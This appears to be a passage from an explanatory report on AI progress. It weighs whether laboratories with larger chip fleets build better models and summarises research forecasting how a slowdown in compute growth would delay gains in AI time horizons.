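The table gives a clear comparison for six of the ten possible pairs of the five laboratories. In five of those six, the laboratory with the larger estimated fleet also has the better model. In the sixth, Anthropic ranks above DeepMind despite a smaller estimated fleet. The rough test used for the fleet rankings gives about a one-in-five chance that Anthropic actually had the larger fleet.

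This only weakly supports the idea that fleets matter. If we picked two of the five laboratories at random, their fleets would rank first and second, or first and third, one time in five. Depending on the order within the two groups, between five and nine of the ten pairs of laboratories could agree, and chance alone would give five on average. Even nine agreeing pairs would occur by chance about one time in 24.

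The December 2025 ranking may also not describe the fleets that produced the models of late 2026, because laboratories probably trained those models on chips they had during 2026, which in Anthropic's case included chips rented from SpaceX. A ranking closer in time to the models still wouldn't show whether larger fleets led to better models or the reverse, since a laboratory with a good model earns more money and can rent more chips. If the fleet estimates are right, the five laboratories are enough to reject a strict rule that the larger fleet always produces the better model, but not to measure how much capability each additional chip adds.

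### If compute growth slows

The growth of training compute may slow before 2030, as the previous section explained. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much this would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

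Their forecast depends on several assumptions:

- Experimental compute is the only thing that limits improvements in algorithms, so neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a shortage of it.
- Experiments and final runs keep constant shares of R&D compute.
- The relationship between effective compute and time horizon stays the same as models improve.
- OpenAI's compute spending follows the company's own projections to 2030, then keeps growing at the rate for 2029–2030.
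- Each dollar buys more FLOP every year, at the same rate of improvement as in 2018–2025.

Under these assumptions, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and time horizons would double about every 14 months. Five more doublings would then take almost six years instead of about three.

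Under OpenAI's projections, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with similar methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within them. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are too few to confirm the relationship.

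Recent progress fits their assumption of steady growth less well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability has improved almost twice as fast since April 2024, while growth in the world's AI computing power has not sped up. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases where none had occurred. If the faster trend is real and continues, a one-month time horizon would arrive earlier than either date in the forecast. The delay would probably be shorter too, because more of the progress would happen before compute growth slowed.

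The two papers differ most on what would happen if compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of time horizons would fall toward zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods and data would still add about 0.3 units of ability a year, compared with the recent pace of 0.55. But their estimate comes from years when laboratories were rapidly expanding their research compute, so it may apply only if final training runs stop growing while chip fleets continue to grow.
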